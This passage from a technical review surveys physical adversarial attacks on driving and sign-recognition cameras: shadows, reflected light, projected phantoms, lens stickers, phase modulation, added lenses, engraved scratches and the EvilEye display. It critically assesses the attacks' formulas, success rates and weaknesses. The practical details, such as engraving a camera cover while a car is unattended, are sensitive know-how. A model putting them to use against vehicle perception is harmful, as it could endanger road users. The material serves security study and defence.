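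With k at 0.43, an untargeted attack succeeded on 98.23 per cent of the test images for LISA-CNN and 90.47 per cent for GTSRB-CNN, using an average of about 91 and 127 queries to the classifier respectively. Both networks have the same design as those in the sticker experiment. With fainter shadows, at a k of 0.70, the success rates fell to 72.71 and 66.73 per cent. These figures apply to well-lit signs, because Zhong and colleagues had removed images that were dark or already in shadow. When they cast real shadows on signs and moved a camera towards them, the classifier was wrong more than 95 per cent of the time.

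A shadow is one large change with a simple shape, so these results fit poorly with the picture of an adversarial example as a sum of many tiny, precisely chosen changes. A classifier that fails on such a shadow might also fail on the shadow of a branch or a lamp post. The simple shape also limits the attacker, because it leaves few choices. Zhong and colleagues found it difficult to produce a chosen wrong class with a shadow, so they accepted any wrong class and then adjusted the triangle to make that class stable across views. The sun also moves, so a shadow from a fixed object stays in the right place only for a while.

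*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) applied the shadow attack to Street View pictures of real signs. The program had to find the sign's outline in each picture because the outline changes with the viewing angle.

An attacker can also add light to an object by reflecting sunlight onto it. *RFLA* (2023) addresses the weakness of other optical attacks in daytime by using a mirror to throw a coloured geometric shape onto the object. An optimisation process chooses the shape, its colour and its transparency. The attack succeeded in more than 99 per cent of digital tests on several datasets and models, and further tests used real sunlight or a flashlight. A flat mirror can at best reflect nearly all the direct sunlight that hits it, so it could roughly double the light on a sunlit surface, less whatever the coloured filter absorbs. The projector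 in the example above adds only 11 per cent. The reflected beam brightens and dims with the sun, but under cloud there is no direct sunlight to reflect.

### Phantom objects

Nassi and colleagues also used a projector, to show pictures of things that were not there, such as a pedestrian on the road or a sign on a wall, which they called phantoms. OPAD and SLAP alter the appearance of a real object until the model mislabels or misses it, whereas a phantom needs no real object and no optimised pattern. The detector correctly labels the picture as a pedestrian or a sign, but the system mistakes a flat patch of light for a solid object.

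The attacker does not need to know the model's weights or calculate gradients, because any picture that the detector recognises will work. Training the network to ignore small perturbations would not help, because the network is meant to recognise a clear picture of a pedestrian. A defence has to use other evidence, such as whether the object has depth or whether a sign would plausibly hang in that place.

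DiffSign posters and phantoms both add a false object to the scene. Most participants in the user study did not recognise the poster as a sign, whereas anyone can recognise a phantom pedestrian and can usually tell that it is only a projection. Like other projected attacks, phantoms work less well in daylight, because the picture has to be bright enough for the camera to record its outline.

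## Stickers, added optics and scratches on the lens

A pattern on a lens, unlike one on a sign, stays in the same part of every frame wherever the camera points, so the attacker never has to touch or light the signs along a route. But the pattern is too close to the lens for the camera to focus on it.

### Why a pattern on the lens turns into soft blobs

When a camera focuses on a distant scene, the lens sends light from each direction to a different point on the sensor. The light for each point arrives as a parallel bundle as wide as the aperture. If a transparent sheet is in front of the lens, the bundle crosses a patch of the sheet of the same width, and the image point records an average over that patch. The patches for neighboring image points overlap almost completely, so the sheet changes both points in almost the same way.

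Suppose the aperture is 2 mm wide, the sheet is 10 mm in front of it, and the camera has a 60-degree field of view. Between the left and right edges of the image, the centre of the patch moves across the sheet by

2 × 10 mm × tan 30° ≈ 11.5 mm

Patches 2 mm wide fit into that distance 5.8 times, so about six independent blobs fit across the image, and about 33 fit in a square image. With three colour values per blob, the attacker controls about 100 numbers, while someone who can edit the pixels of a 224 × 224 picture controls 150,528.

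In general, the number of blobs across the image is 2d·tan(θ/2)/A, where d is the distance from the sheet to the aperture, θ the field of view and A the width of the aperture. A formula for defocus blur from He and colleagues gives the same count. For a camera focused far away, the blur on the sensor is about A·f/d wide, where f is the focal length. Dividing the image width, 2f·tan(θ/2), by the blur width cancels f. Moving the sheet ten times farther away would allow 58 blobs, but the sheet would have to be more than 11 cm wide. If the sheet is directly at the aperture, the light for every image point passes through the same patch, so the sheet can only tint the whole picture.

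The averaging also makes opaque dots look translucent. A black dot 0.5 mm wide covers a sixteenth of a 2 mm patch and darkens the affected part of the image by about 6 per cent. A dot half as wide darkens it by 1.6 per cent, but the blurred spot hardly shrinks. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter found that, below a certain size, smaller printed dots produced fainter spots of the same size.

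### Coloured dots that change the class

Li and colleagues modelled each dot as a soft spot of colour γ that mixes with the original pixel x:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·γ, with α = α_max · exp(−d^β)

Here d is the squared distance from the centre of the spot, divided by the square of its radius. The spot is strongest at the centre, where α equals α_max, and β determines how sharply it fades.

A printer and a lens cannot produce most of the spots this formula can describe. The researchers therefore photographed a scene with and without a single printed dot and adjusted the formula until the simulated spot matched the real one. After repeating this for 50 dots, they fixed the size, strength and softness, so the attack could vary only each dot's position and its colour, which had to be one of ten printable ones. Without these limits, one simulated pattern made the ResNet-50 classifier label 83 per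 cent of street-sign images as a projector, but it was too opaque to go unnoticed and needed colours that a printed sheet cannot produce.

One sticker has to work on every view of an object, so the search used about 1,000 photographs of a single class to find dots that lowered the classifier's confidence in the true class and raised its confidence in the target class across all of them. The program tried each dot in turn at every point of a 45 × 45 grid in all ten colours and kept the best choice, cycling through the dots until the result stopped improving. It then used the classifier's gradients to adjust the positions, which made this a white-box attack on ResNet-50.

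Li and colleagues put six-dot stickers on a real camera and filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug from many angles, in five videos of 1,000 frames each. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class in about 52 per cent of frames and the correct class in 27 per cent. The most effective sticker made the classifier label the street sign a guitar pick in 605 frames, and the least effective made it label the mug a candle in 427. They filmed no control video without a sticker, but awkward viewing angles alone would rarely produce the chosen class so often.

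The videos are an easier test than a set of varied photographs, because every frame of a video shows the same object. On ImageNet test photographs, which show many different objects of each class, simulated six-dot stickers made the classifier label keyboards as mice in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent in the video. In a simulation of the same attack, the success rate rose from 27.9 per cent with one dot to 49.6 per cent with ten, but more dots are easier to notice. Each sticker worked for only one true class and one target class, a restriction that Han and colleagues later removed with their transparent display.

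### Hiding stop signs from a detector

A detector considers thousands of candidate rectangles in each frame, and a sign may appear anywhere among the blobs. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, tried to make a detector miss every stop sign and still find everything else. Their patch had eight soft ovals, and the optimisation could move, resize, skew and recolour them. The objective combined four penalties:

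- the detector's confidence that it had found a stop sign
- the overlap between its rectangle and the real sign
- any change in its confidence about other classes
- colours that a printer cannot reproduce

The patch was optimised on the detector YOLOv5 and evaluated by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. In digital tests, the patch reduced average precision for stop signs from 95.2 to 52.7 per cent, while average precision for other classes was 82.7 per cent with the patch. The patch also worked on detectors it was not optimised on, reducing average precision for stop signs from 94.3 to 54.5 per cent on Faster R-CNN and from 81.5 to 57.4 per cent on YOLOv2.

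For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the patch, put it on a webcam and filmed a computer screen playing driving videos. The table shows the share of objects the detector missed.

| Sheet on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Eight random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

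Random ovals hid a fifth of the signs, so optimisation roughly doubled the effect. It did almost no extra harm to the detection of other objects, which is better evidence that the attack was selective. But the detector still picked up more than half the signs, and in most scenes it eventually found the sign, though very late. The test also used a screen in a laboratory, which has none of the glare or large changes in brightness of a real road.

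Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. The car displayed a red traffic light as green through cyan film and failed to detect a stop sign through red film. These demonstrations used no optimised pattern and have no success rates. In the laboratory, similar films made the detector miss more than 80 per cent of all other objects, so such a film would probably cause a car much wider problems than one misread light. Guesmi and colleagues list later variants of the lens sticker, including one that imitates raindrops.

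### Changing the phase of the light inside the optics

A tinted sheet at the aperture can only tint the whole picture, but a device that delays light can do more there. *Light Lies* (Kim, Kim and Song, 2021) used a spatial light modulator, a computer-controlled panel whose pixels each delay the light by a chosen fraction of a wavelength. The panel sat in the Fourier plane of an optical system, where light is arranged by the fineness of the image detail it carries, with broad shapes near the centre and fine texture farther out.

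If φ(u) is the delay at position u, the light passing through the aperture is multiplied by

H(u) = exp(jφ(u)) inside the aperture, and 0 outside it

where j is the imaginary unit. The squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of H is the point spread function, the small spot into which the system spreads the light from a single point. The recorded image is the undisturbed image convolved with this function, which means that every point spreads in the same way. The attacker therefore cannot paint a blob on one part of the picture, but can slightly reshape all its edges and textures.

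The attack searches for the delays that minimise

λ‖X̂ − X‖₂ − ℓ(y, F(X̂))

where X is the original image, X̂ the altered one, y the correct class and ℓ the classifier's loss. A large λ keeps the two images similar. The program starts with a large value and lowers it until the classifier makes a mistake. The attack is untargeted and needs the classifier's gradients.

In a simulation with 1,000 photographs, the attack cut accuracy from 89.6 to 33.4 per cent on ResNet-50 and from 84.0 to 26.0 per cent on VGG-16. Random delays that distorted the image about as much hardly changed accuracy. Kim and colleagues then built the system on an optical bench and photographed ten objects. Both classifiers named all ten correctly without the attack and none with it. Ordinary lens faults of similar strength, such as defocus and astigmatism, caused no errors on ResNet-50 and one error in ten on VGG-16.

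The perturbation is much harder to see than a sticker, but it is specific to one object and one model. Images designed for ResNet-50 reduced VGG-16's accuracy only to 79.2 per cent. The attack also requires a camera with a built-in modulator, as some microscopes and holographic systems have, and control of the computer that operates it. Car cameras and phones are therefore poor targets.

### An extra lens that changes apparent distance

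Some driving systems estimate distance from a single camera image, a task called monocular depth estimation. A single image isn't enough to determine distance, since a small car nearby can look the same as a large one far away. A neural network must therefore rely on cues learned in training, such as the apparent size of a vehicle. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, changed the apparent size of objects by placing a second lens in front of the camera. A concave lens makes objects look smaller and therefore farther away, and a convex lens can make them look larger and closer. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network.

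In a simple camera model, apparent size is inversely proportional to distance. For objects much farther away than the gap between the two lenses, the formula for a concave lens simplifies to

apparent distance / true distance ≈ 1 + (b − f_c)/F

where b is the gap, f_c the focal length of the camera and F that of the added lens, taken as a positive number. If the fraction is 0.2, a car 10 metres away should appear to be at 12 metres, and one 50 metres away at 60.

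Networks only partly follow the rule that an object's estimated distance is inversely proportional to its size in the image. When Zhou and colleagues digitally tripled the size of part of an image, Monodepth2's estimate of the distance to a vehicle fell from 24.7 to 11.4 metres, not to the 8.2 the rule predicts. When they shrank part of another image to 0.6 times its size, the estimate rose from 14.0 to only 14.8 metres, although the rule predicts 23.3. Other cues, such as the vehicle's position in the picture, probably limited the change. The small increase matters because overestimating the distance makes a car brake too late.

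Zhou and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48 per cent for concave lenses and 29.84 per cent for convex ones in physical tests. These rates measure how far the network's estimate was from the distance that the lens formula predicted, not how far the lens shifted the estimate, so a lower rate means a more accurate attack. Without any added lens, the estimates were already 3 to 15 per cent from the true distance. The table gives the individual measurements, which are more informative, for the concave arrangement with the largest predicted effect.

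| True distance | Predicted with lens | Phone: without lens, with lens | Research car: without lens, with lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 8.8 m | 6.9 m, 6.9 m | 6.5 m, 5.1 m |
| 9 m | 13.2 m | 9.9 m, 13.6 m | 8.6 m, 10.6 m |
| 12 m | 17.6 m | 12.7 m, 16.7 m | 11.7 m, 12.3 m |

On the phone, the lens made the target look about 4 metres farther away at the two longer distances, but no farther at 6 metres. On the research car, it added at most 2 metres, and at 6 metres it made the target look closer. Convex lenses often blurred the target so badly that the object detector failed to detect it, and the reported average leaves those cases out. A monitoring system could also use the blur as a sign of tampering.

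The researchers wrote a false distance into the simulator's depth map, and the simulated car braked too late and hit the vehicle in front. The crash illustrates what such an error could cause, but the simulation did not test whether a lens would produce the error.

### Scratches that need a bright light

A sticker or an extra lens changes every frame and looks out of place to anyone who inspects the camera. SLASH, a 2026 attack by He and colleagues, uses one or two small scratches that resemble ordinary wear. The scratches have almost no visible effect in diffuse light, but they scatter part of the light from a compact bright source, such as a headlamp, into a streak on the image that a depth network cannot separate from the scene.

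The streak's appearance depends largely on the blur geometry. In the model He and colleagues use, the scratch projects onto the image as a straight line, and the streak lies along it, centred on the point closest to the lamp. The streak dims as the lamp moves away from the line. Its length equals the width of the defocus blur, which depends on the camera, not the attacker. If the lamp belongs to the target car, the streak moves with the car from frame to frame, whereas a sticker's blobs stay in place.

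Each scratch has only two free parameters, its angle and its offset from the centre, so a pair has four. The search simulates the streaks from the same scratches in every frame of a sequence of 3 to 20 frames. It then adjusts the scratches to lower or raise the average distance that the depth network predicts inside the target's rectangle. The search needs the network's output but no gradients, and it stops after 100 trials.

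He and colleagues tested this with simulated streaks on 892 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with distances measured by lidar, a laser range sensor. The table shows the results at night as percentages of the true distance. The first column of figures gives the network's error on clean images, and the others give the change from that error.

| Depth network | Clean error | Random scratches | Optimised for closer | Optimised for farther |
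|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

In the headline result, vehicles appeared up to 32 per cent closer with one network, md4all, and up to 36 per cent farther away with another, DCPI-Depth. These percentages measure how much the attack shifted the distance estimate, not the final error. With md4all's average figures, a car 20 metres away appears at 22.8 metres in the clean image and at 16.3 metres in the attacked one, so part of the shift cancels an existing overestimate. With DCPI-Depth, the estimate for the same car rises from 20.6 to 27.8 metres. Distance estimates from detectors that place vehicles in three dimensions shifted less, by at most 8.5 per cent.

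An attacker has to make the scratch before the camera sees its target. On scenes and vehicles that the search had not used, but with the target at a similar distance and angle, the scratches kept between 24 and 92 per cent of their effect, depending on the network, the light and the direction. The scratches also had a substantial effect on other models, but that effect was hard to control. Scratches designed for DCPI-Depth shifted md4all's estimates by 23.7 per cent towards the camera, although DCPI-Depth itself mostly errs away from the camera. Scratches designed for depth networks barely changed the distances estimated by the three-dimensional detectors, but made them lose 13 to 52 per cent of the targets.

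### Physical tests of the scratches

For the physical tests, He and colleagues stacked two cameras, each with a transparent cover, and scratched only one of the covers. They had optimised the scratches on nuScenes and engraved them by hand. They had no measured distances for the outdoor tests, so they compared the scratched camera's estimate with the clean camera's.

In tests with a parked car and light from different angles, the detector OVM3D estimated that the car was up to 10.7 per cent closer by day and 16.9 per cent farther away at night. At most other daytime angles, the change was close to normal variation. When headlights shone straight at the camera at night, the detector failed to detect the car in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1 per cent of frames from the clean one.

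In a second test the car drove towards the cameras. The effect was strongest between about 15 and 30 metres, and in the largest daytime case md4all's estimate of the car's distance rose from roughly 20 to 26 metres. Two controls support the view that the lit scratch caused the shift. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by only 0.1 per cent for md4all and 1.6 per cent for OVM3D. With clean covers on both cameras, their estimates differed by up to 5.7 per cent at night, which casts doubt on the smaller night-time shifts but not on the largest ones.

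He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates distance by comparing two views. Despite the second view, the camera reported a surface about 2 metres away in the affected region, where the real one was 21 metres away.

The attacker needs unattended access to the camera only once, for example while the car is parked or in a workshop. The engraving need not be perfect, since in simulation the attack kept at least 76 per cent of its effect when the angle was off by 5 degrees. The attack works only if the target passes through the right range of distances and angles with a suitable light present, and it fails when many other lamps produce streaks that cover the target.

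He and colleagues tested only covers mounted directly in front of the lens. Many driving cameras are inside the cabin, behind a curved, coated windscreen that may be farther from the lens than those covers were. In their model, moving the scratch from 13 to 20 mm away from the aperture shortens the streak by 35 per cent, so results from a lens cover may not apply to a scratched windscreen.

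## A transparent display in front of the camera

A sticker or scratch is fixed once the attacker makes it, so one pattern has to work on every sign along a route. Han and colleagues removed this restriction with EvilEye, a small device in front of the lens that adds a changeable pattern of light to what the camera films.

The device's main optical part is a beam splitter, a partly reflecting piece of glass set at an angle. Light from the road passes through the glass, while light from a small screen at the side bounces off it into the lens, so the camera records the road with the screen's pattern on top. Augmented-reality glasses and head-up displays in cars overlay text on the view in much the same way.

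During a drive, an auxiliary sensor identifies the sign about to come into view. The sensor could be a second camera with its own detector, or a GPS receiver combined with a map of traffic signs. Alternatively, a person could watch the car and control the device remotely. The device then looks up the pattern the attacker prepared for that type of sign and displays it while the camera films the sign. The screen can stay dark between signs.

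Han and colleagues assume the victim has some protection. A car may switch off automated steering when it detects an obstruction on the camera, and people may review the footage after an accident. An attacker therefore can't simply cover the lens or display a picture of a different sign. The researchers wanted their patterns to look like a camera fault, such as the coloured fringes from a poor lens.

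### Adding light to the scene

Let S be the light that one point of the scene would send to the camera, and R the light from the screen that arrives at the same point in the image. If the beam splitter passes half of the light and reflects the other half, the camera receives

(S + R)/2

The screen's pattern can only add light. It can tint the red of a stop sign or reduce the contrast between the red paint and the white letters, but it can't darken the letters the way an ink dot on a sticker can. The glass blocks half of the scene's light even when the screen is dark, so switching the pattern off doesn't restore the original picture exactly.

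The pattern's strength depends on the ratio of R to S, which halves when the daylight doubles. A projector aimed at a sign has the same problem, but its light has to travel to the sign and reflect off the paint. EvilEye's screen is right next to the lens, which Han and colleagues give as one reason the attack still works in bright surroundings.

They write the recorded image as x + I_p, where x is the image without the attack and I_p is the pattern as the camera records it. The attack succeeds if F(x + I_p) ≠ y, where y is the sign's true class. This sum is exact for light but only approximate for pixel values, because tone mapping compresses bright values. A common tone curve raises the light level to the power 1/2.2. With that curve, adding 0.1 to a light level of 0.05 raises the pixel value from 0.26 to 0.42, but adding 0.1 to a level of 0.5 raises it only from 0.73 to 0.79. A pattern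 photographed against a dark background will therefore change a sunlit sign less than the sum predicts.

### A pattern made of soft dots

The screen is too close to the lens for the camera to focus on it, so fine detail would blur away. Like the designers of the earlier camera sticker, Han and colleagues built their patterns from soft coloured dots. The digital pattern has the value

I_d(i, j) = Σ_k α_max · exp(−β · d_k) · γ_k

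at row i and column j, where γ_k is the colour of dot k, a set of red, green and blue values. As in the sticker formula, d_k is the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by the square of its radius, and α_max is the strength at the centre. A larger β makes the dot fade faster. With β = 1, the strength one radius from the centre is 37 per cent of the maximum. Where dots overlap, their colours add up.

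The attack fixes the size and softness of the dots and varies only their positions and colours, so each dot has five adjustable values. The final patterns had 100 dots, or 500 values. Blur makes neighbouring dots overlap in the recorded image, so the attacker has less control over it than 500 independent values would give.

### Learning how the camera records the pattern

The colours of the screen don't match the camera's colour filters, the optics blur and distort the dots, and the image signal processor changes the values again. Modelling each effect separately would be complicated, so Han and colleagues trained a neural network T to predict the combined result, I_p = T(I_d).

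The researchers displayed 10,000 random dot patterns and took two photographs for each, one with the pattern on and one with it off. Subtracting the second photograph from the first left the pattern as the camera recorded it. They used 80 per cent of the pairs for training and the rest for validation.

The network was a U-Net, which first shrinks an image to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. Training minimised

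(1 − a) · MSE(T(I_d), I_p) + a · LPIPS(T(I_d), I_p)

MSE, the mean squared difference between the two images' pixel values, mainly keeps the colours accurate. LPIPS, which compares the features that another neural network extracts from the images, helps preserve the pattern's structure. The constant a sets the balance between the two terms.

The U-Net's mean squared error was 0.000195 with pixel values from 0 to 1, so its typical error, the square root, was about 1.4 per cent of the full range. Two simpler networks with a similar number of weights had typical errors of 3.8 and 9.3 per cent. A more accurate mapping should give the attacker better gradients, but Han and colleagues don't report success rates for attacks designed with the weaker mappings, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

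The mapping applies to one camera and one display. When the researchers also let the size and strength of the dots vary, the network did not learn a reliable mapping from the available data. They describe training the network with patterns of 10, 30 and 50 dots but do not report its accuracy for the 100 dots used in the final attack.

### One pattern for each type of sign

A pattern computed for a single frame would be out of date by the next one. Han and colleagues therefore looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on as many images of one type of sign as possible. With θ for the positions and colours of the dots, the problem is

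minimise over θ: E_{x|y} [ ℓ(F(x + T(I_d(θ)))) ]

E is the average over images x of sign type y. The researchers used 1,000 images of each type, with different backgrounds, distances, angles and light levels, so the average is a form of expectation over transformation.

For the classifier, the loss ℓ is 1 divided by the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, ℓ falls from about 9.5 to about 0.43. For a detector, ℓ is the average stop-sign score of all the rectangles it predicts. Both versions are untargeted. Han and colleagues illustrate the attack with a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, but their success rates include any misclassification.

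Gradient descent alone worked poorly because the result depended heavily on where the dots started. The search therefore begins with a coarse stage that places one dot at a time, as in the search for the camera sticker. With 100 positions and 10 colours, for example, each dot has 1,000 options. Testing every combination for six dots would take 10¹⁸ trials, while one pass through the dots takes 6,000. The second stage calculates gradients through both the victim model and the mapping network, which makes the attack white-box, and uses the sign of the gradient to adjust the positions and colours in small steps.

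All of this happens before the drive. Han and colleagues note that current portable hardware may be too slow to compute patterns in real time, so EvilEye is dynamic in that it switches between stored patterns.

### Success rates in dim and bright light

The researchers tested three models. They trained one, ResNet-50, to classify 17 types of American traffic sign, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy. The other two, Faster R-CNN and YOLO v3, were ready-made detectors trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Stop signs are the only traffic signs labelled in COCO, so the detector results cover only stop signs.

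Indoors, the researchers filmed small model signs from different distances and angles, using a floodlight to raise the light level from 120 to as much as 3,000 lux. Without any defence, ResNet-50 misclassified every frame at each tested level from 120 to 600 lux, 92.7 per cent of frames at 1,500 lux and 88.7 per cent at 3,000 lux. The detectors recovered more in strong light.

Han and colleagues ran the outdoor tests on a road, using the whole set-up. The success rate against the classifier stayed high at every light level. Against the detectors, the attack was almost perfect up to 600 lux and weaker but still effective up to 3,000 lux. Han and colleagues write that earlier light-based attacks had worked only up to 120 lux, which was the light level in the road test of SLAP, the projector attack. Indoors, however, Lovisotto and colleagues used SLAP to hide the stop sign from YOLOv3 in 96.5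 per cent of frames at 300 lux, though in only 17.8 per cent at 600 lux. EvilEye therefore still has an advantage, but a smaller one than Han and colleagues claim.

The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time at 60,000 lux, in direct sunlight. The researchers had covered the front of the display with a grey filter that blocked about 90 per cent of the light. The filter dims the scene but not the screen, so the camera receives (0.1·S + R)/2, and the pattern is ten times as strong relative to the scene as it would be without the filter. About as much light reaches the camera from a sign in 60,000 lux as would from an unfiltered sign in 6,000 lux. The result shows that an attacker can compensate for sunlight with a darker filter, but the screen did not have to compete with sunlight at full brightness.

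### Changing patterns compared with one fixed pattern

To measure the benefit of switching, Han and colleagues drew 1,000 routes, each with about 100 signs, from a map of real traffic signs. In one simulation, the attacker displayed the pattern designed for each sign as the car reached it. In the other, a single pattern, optimised on images of all the sign types together, stayed on for the whole route. The changing patterns had a clearly higher average success rate, though the researchers report the rates only in a chart.

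An attacker who always knows which sign is next can hardly do worse by switching. Let p_y be the share of signs of type y, and L_y(θ) the loss of pattern θ on that type. Then

Σ_y p_y · min_θ L_y(θ) ≤ min_θ Σ_y p_y · L_y(θ)

The left side uses the best pattern for each type, and the right side uses the best single pattern for all of them. The inequality holds because an attacker who can choose a pattern for each type could use the same one for all of them. The simulation could therefore provide only one new piece of information, the size of the benefit.

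In practice the auxiliary sensor will make mistakes. If, to use invented figures, the right pattern works on 95 per cent of signs, a pattern meant for another sign on 40 per cent, and the fixed pattern on 70 per cent, switching beats the fixed pattern only when the sensor is right more than about 55 per cent of the time, because (70 − 40)/(95 − 40) ≈ 0.55. Han and colleagues assumed an accurate position and map and reported no tests of the sensor or of delays in switching. Both simulated attackers also used patterns made for the display, so the comparison doesn't show how EvilEye would compare with a printed sticker.

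An earlier experiment with screens had mixed results. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to a parked car and filmed it from four metres away in an underground car park. They prepared patterns for different viewing angles and switched them by hand as the camera moved. They designed the patterns to lower either the score for the class "car" or the product of that score and the detector's confidence that an object was present. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector, YOLOv2, did not report a car.

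| View | Score that the attack lowered | One pattern | Two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back | Class | 62.4% | 81% |
| Back | Product | 74% | 67.6% |
| Side | Class | 9.5% | 5% |
| Side | Product | 90% | 12% |

From the back, switching raised the best rate from 74 to 81 per cent, but three or four patterns did worse than two. From the side, switching made the most effective attack almost useless. The inequality applies to the images used to design the patterns, and the table reports results on new videos, so these results don't contradict it. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, because dividing the training images by angle leaves fewer for each pattern, and Hoory and colleagues had only 471 frames. EvilEye avoided that shortage by using 1,000 images for each type of sign. Sign types are also clearly distinct, whereas viewing angle changes gradually, with no obvious point at which to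 switch.

### Uneven transfer between models

Han and colleagues also tested whether patterns designed for one model worked on another. The table shows the share of frames in which a detector missed the stop sign. The three tests in brighter light used the filter, and the second column gives the equivalent light level if the filter blocked exactly 90 per cent of the light.

| Light | After filter | ResNet-50 to YOLO v3 | ResNet-50 to Faster R-CNN | YOLO v3 to Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN to YOLO v3 |
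|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | no filter | 68.0% | 98.3% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 600 lux | no filter | 13.8% | 33.3% | 86.6% | 32.2% |
| 1,400 lux | 140 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| 5,000 lux | 500 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40,000 lux | 4,000 lux | 26.8% | 45.1% | 63.3% | 82.2% |

Transfer from detector to classifier almost always failed. Patterns designed for YOLO v3 misled ResNet-50 in 0 per cent of frames at all five light levels. Patterns designed for Faster R-CNN misled it in about 3 per cent of frames at the brightest level and 0 per cent at the other four.

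Han and colleagues explain that the two detectors do the same task and were trained on the same images, while ResNet-50 does a different task and was trained on different images. This fits how well patterns transferred between the detectors, but not why ResNet-50's patterns worked on both. The difference may come partly from how the models decide. A detector misses a sign when its score falls below a fixed threshold, whereas a classifier can give the true class a low score and still be right if the other 16 classes score lower. The projector experiments showed a similar imbalance. At 120 lux, YOLOv3's patterns never worked on GTSRB-CNN, but GTSRB-CNN's patterns worked on YOLOv3 in 40.5 per cent of frames.

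The filter results are also odd. ResNet-50's patterns fooled YOLO v3 in 13.8 per cent of frames at 600 lux without the filter, but in 100 per cent with it, at a light level equivalent to 500 lux. The small difference in light can hardly explain the jump, so something else, such as the exposure, probably changed between the tests. Filming the signs through the filter with a blank screen would have shown how many the detectors missed without any pattern, but Han and colleagues report no such control for the detectors.

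### The 100 per cent against Google Vision

The missing control matters most for the claim about Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever "Stop Sign" was not among the service's top predictions. They report a 100 per cent success rate for patterns from all three models at all five light levels, and conclude that the service is completely unable to defend itself.

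The paper doesn't report how often the service recognised the same model signs with no pattern on the display. If it never recognised them, a blank screen would also have scored 100 per cent.

The figures give reason for suspicion. ResNet-50's patterns became much less effective against YOLO v3 as the light increased from 120 to 600 lux, yet the result for Google Vision stayed at 100 per cent. In the projector experiments, Google Vision's failure rate did depend on the light, falling from between 72 and 100 per cent at 120 lux to between 16 and 24 per cent at 600 lux, depending on the source model.

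Lovisotto and colleagues also checked the service on unaltered signs. It missed most of them beyond 6 metres, so they left those frames out. Their sign was 60 cm wide, so at 6 metres it looked as large as a 3 cm model does at 30 cm. Han and colleagues filmed their models from up to 47 cm away. If the service performed similarly on their images, it would have missed many of the more distant signs without an attack. The comparison is rough because the cameras and test images differed, but it is reason enough not to treat the 100 per cent as a measured effect of EvilEye.

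The evidence for ResNet-50 is better. Han and colleagues plotted its accuracy on unaltered images at several light levels. The detectors' patterns also failed completely against it, which shows that it could still classify the signs through the device.

### From model signs to a moving car

The model signs were about 3 cm wide, compared with 76 cm for a real stop sign. The researchers scaled the distances accordingly, so 47 cm in the test corresponds to 12 metres on the road. This preserves the sign's size in the image and probably changes the blur of the pattern only slightly. The blur is proportional to |1/d − 1/s|, where d is the distance to the display and s is the camera's focusing distance. With a display 5 cm away, focusing at 47 cm instead of 12 metres makes the blur about 10 per cent narrower.

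The scale model also leaves out the vibration and motion blur of a drive, since the sign moved in front of a stationary camera. The tests only went up to the equivalent of 12 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a second. Success at this range doesn't show that the attack would work earlier in the approach, when the sign is farther away and appears smaller in the image.

All tests used one inexpensive camera with fixed exposure and white balance, but cameras on cars normally adjust both. Automatic white balance could partly cancel a coloured tint, and a new exposure setting would change the recorded pattern that the mapping network has to predict. The light in the tests also varied 25-fold, from 120 to 3,000 lux. At a fixed exposure, some images must have been much too dark or too bright, which could have caused errors even without a pattern.

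Han and colleagues acknowledge that each pattern works only with the camera they designed it for, and that new hardware or a software update could weaken the attack. They leave systems with several cameras or other sensors to future work. The models were also old by 2023. ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN date from 2015 and YOLO v3 from 2018. Because the patterns transferred weakly to ResNet-50, there is little reason to assume that they would work on newer networks.

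An attacker also has to reach the camera. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which presents an attack on signs, calls such access unrealistic for films placed in front of a camera. That seems too sweeping, because a parked car is often unattended. But unlike a scratch, which takes a single visit, EvilEye has to stay on the camera, with power and a working sensor, for as long as the attack lasts. The prototype was slightly larger than a smartwatch. Han and colleagues accept that some cameras are hard to reach and see a greater threat to those used for surveillance or authentication, although they tested neither.

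The EvilEye experiments covered only traffic signs, and the device chose its patterns by the type of sign. Later accounts sometimes make the evidence sound broader. Guo and colleagues, for example, credit EvilEye with success rates above 90 per cent in surveillance and driving, and with adjusting the pattern's strength to the surrounding light.

No one appears to have independently replicated EvilEye from 2024 to 2026, or to have published a later attack that uses a display in front of the lens. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the EvilEye paper by Han and colleagues as a 2023 preprint. In their 2026 review of camera-side attacks, He and colleagues discussed stickers and added optics but no displays. The most similar recent attacks put the changeable light elsewhere. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) uses patterns on a phone screen within the scene to mislead face recognition, and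 Agile, by Hui, Li and co-authors, sends adjustable infrared laser light into the camera's sensor.

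## Flicker, exposure timing, flare and infrared

EvilEye needs a device mounted on the camera. Other attacks work from a distance, using infrared light or light that flickers too fast for a person to notice. Cameras record this light differently from the eye, but each attack depends on a feature that only some cameras have, such as a rolling shutter, merged exposures or a sensor without an infrared filter.

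### How flicker turns into stripes

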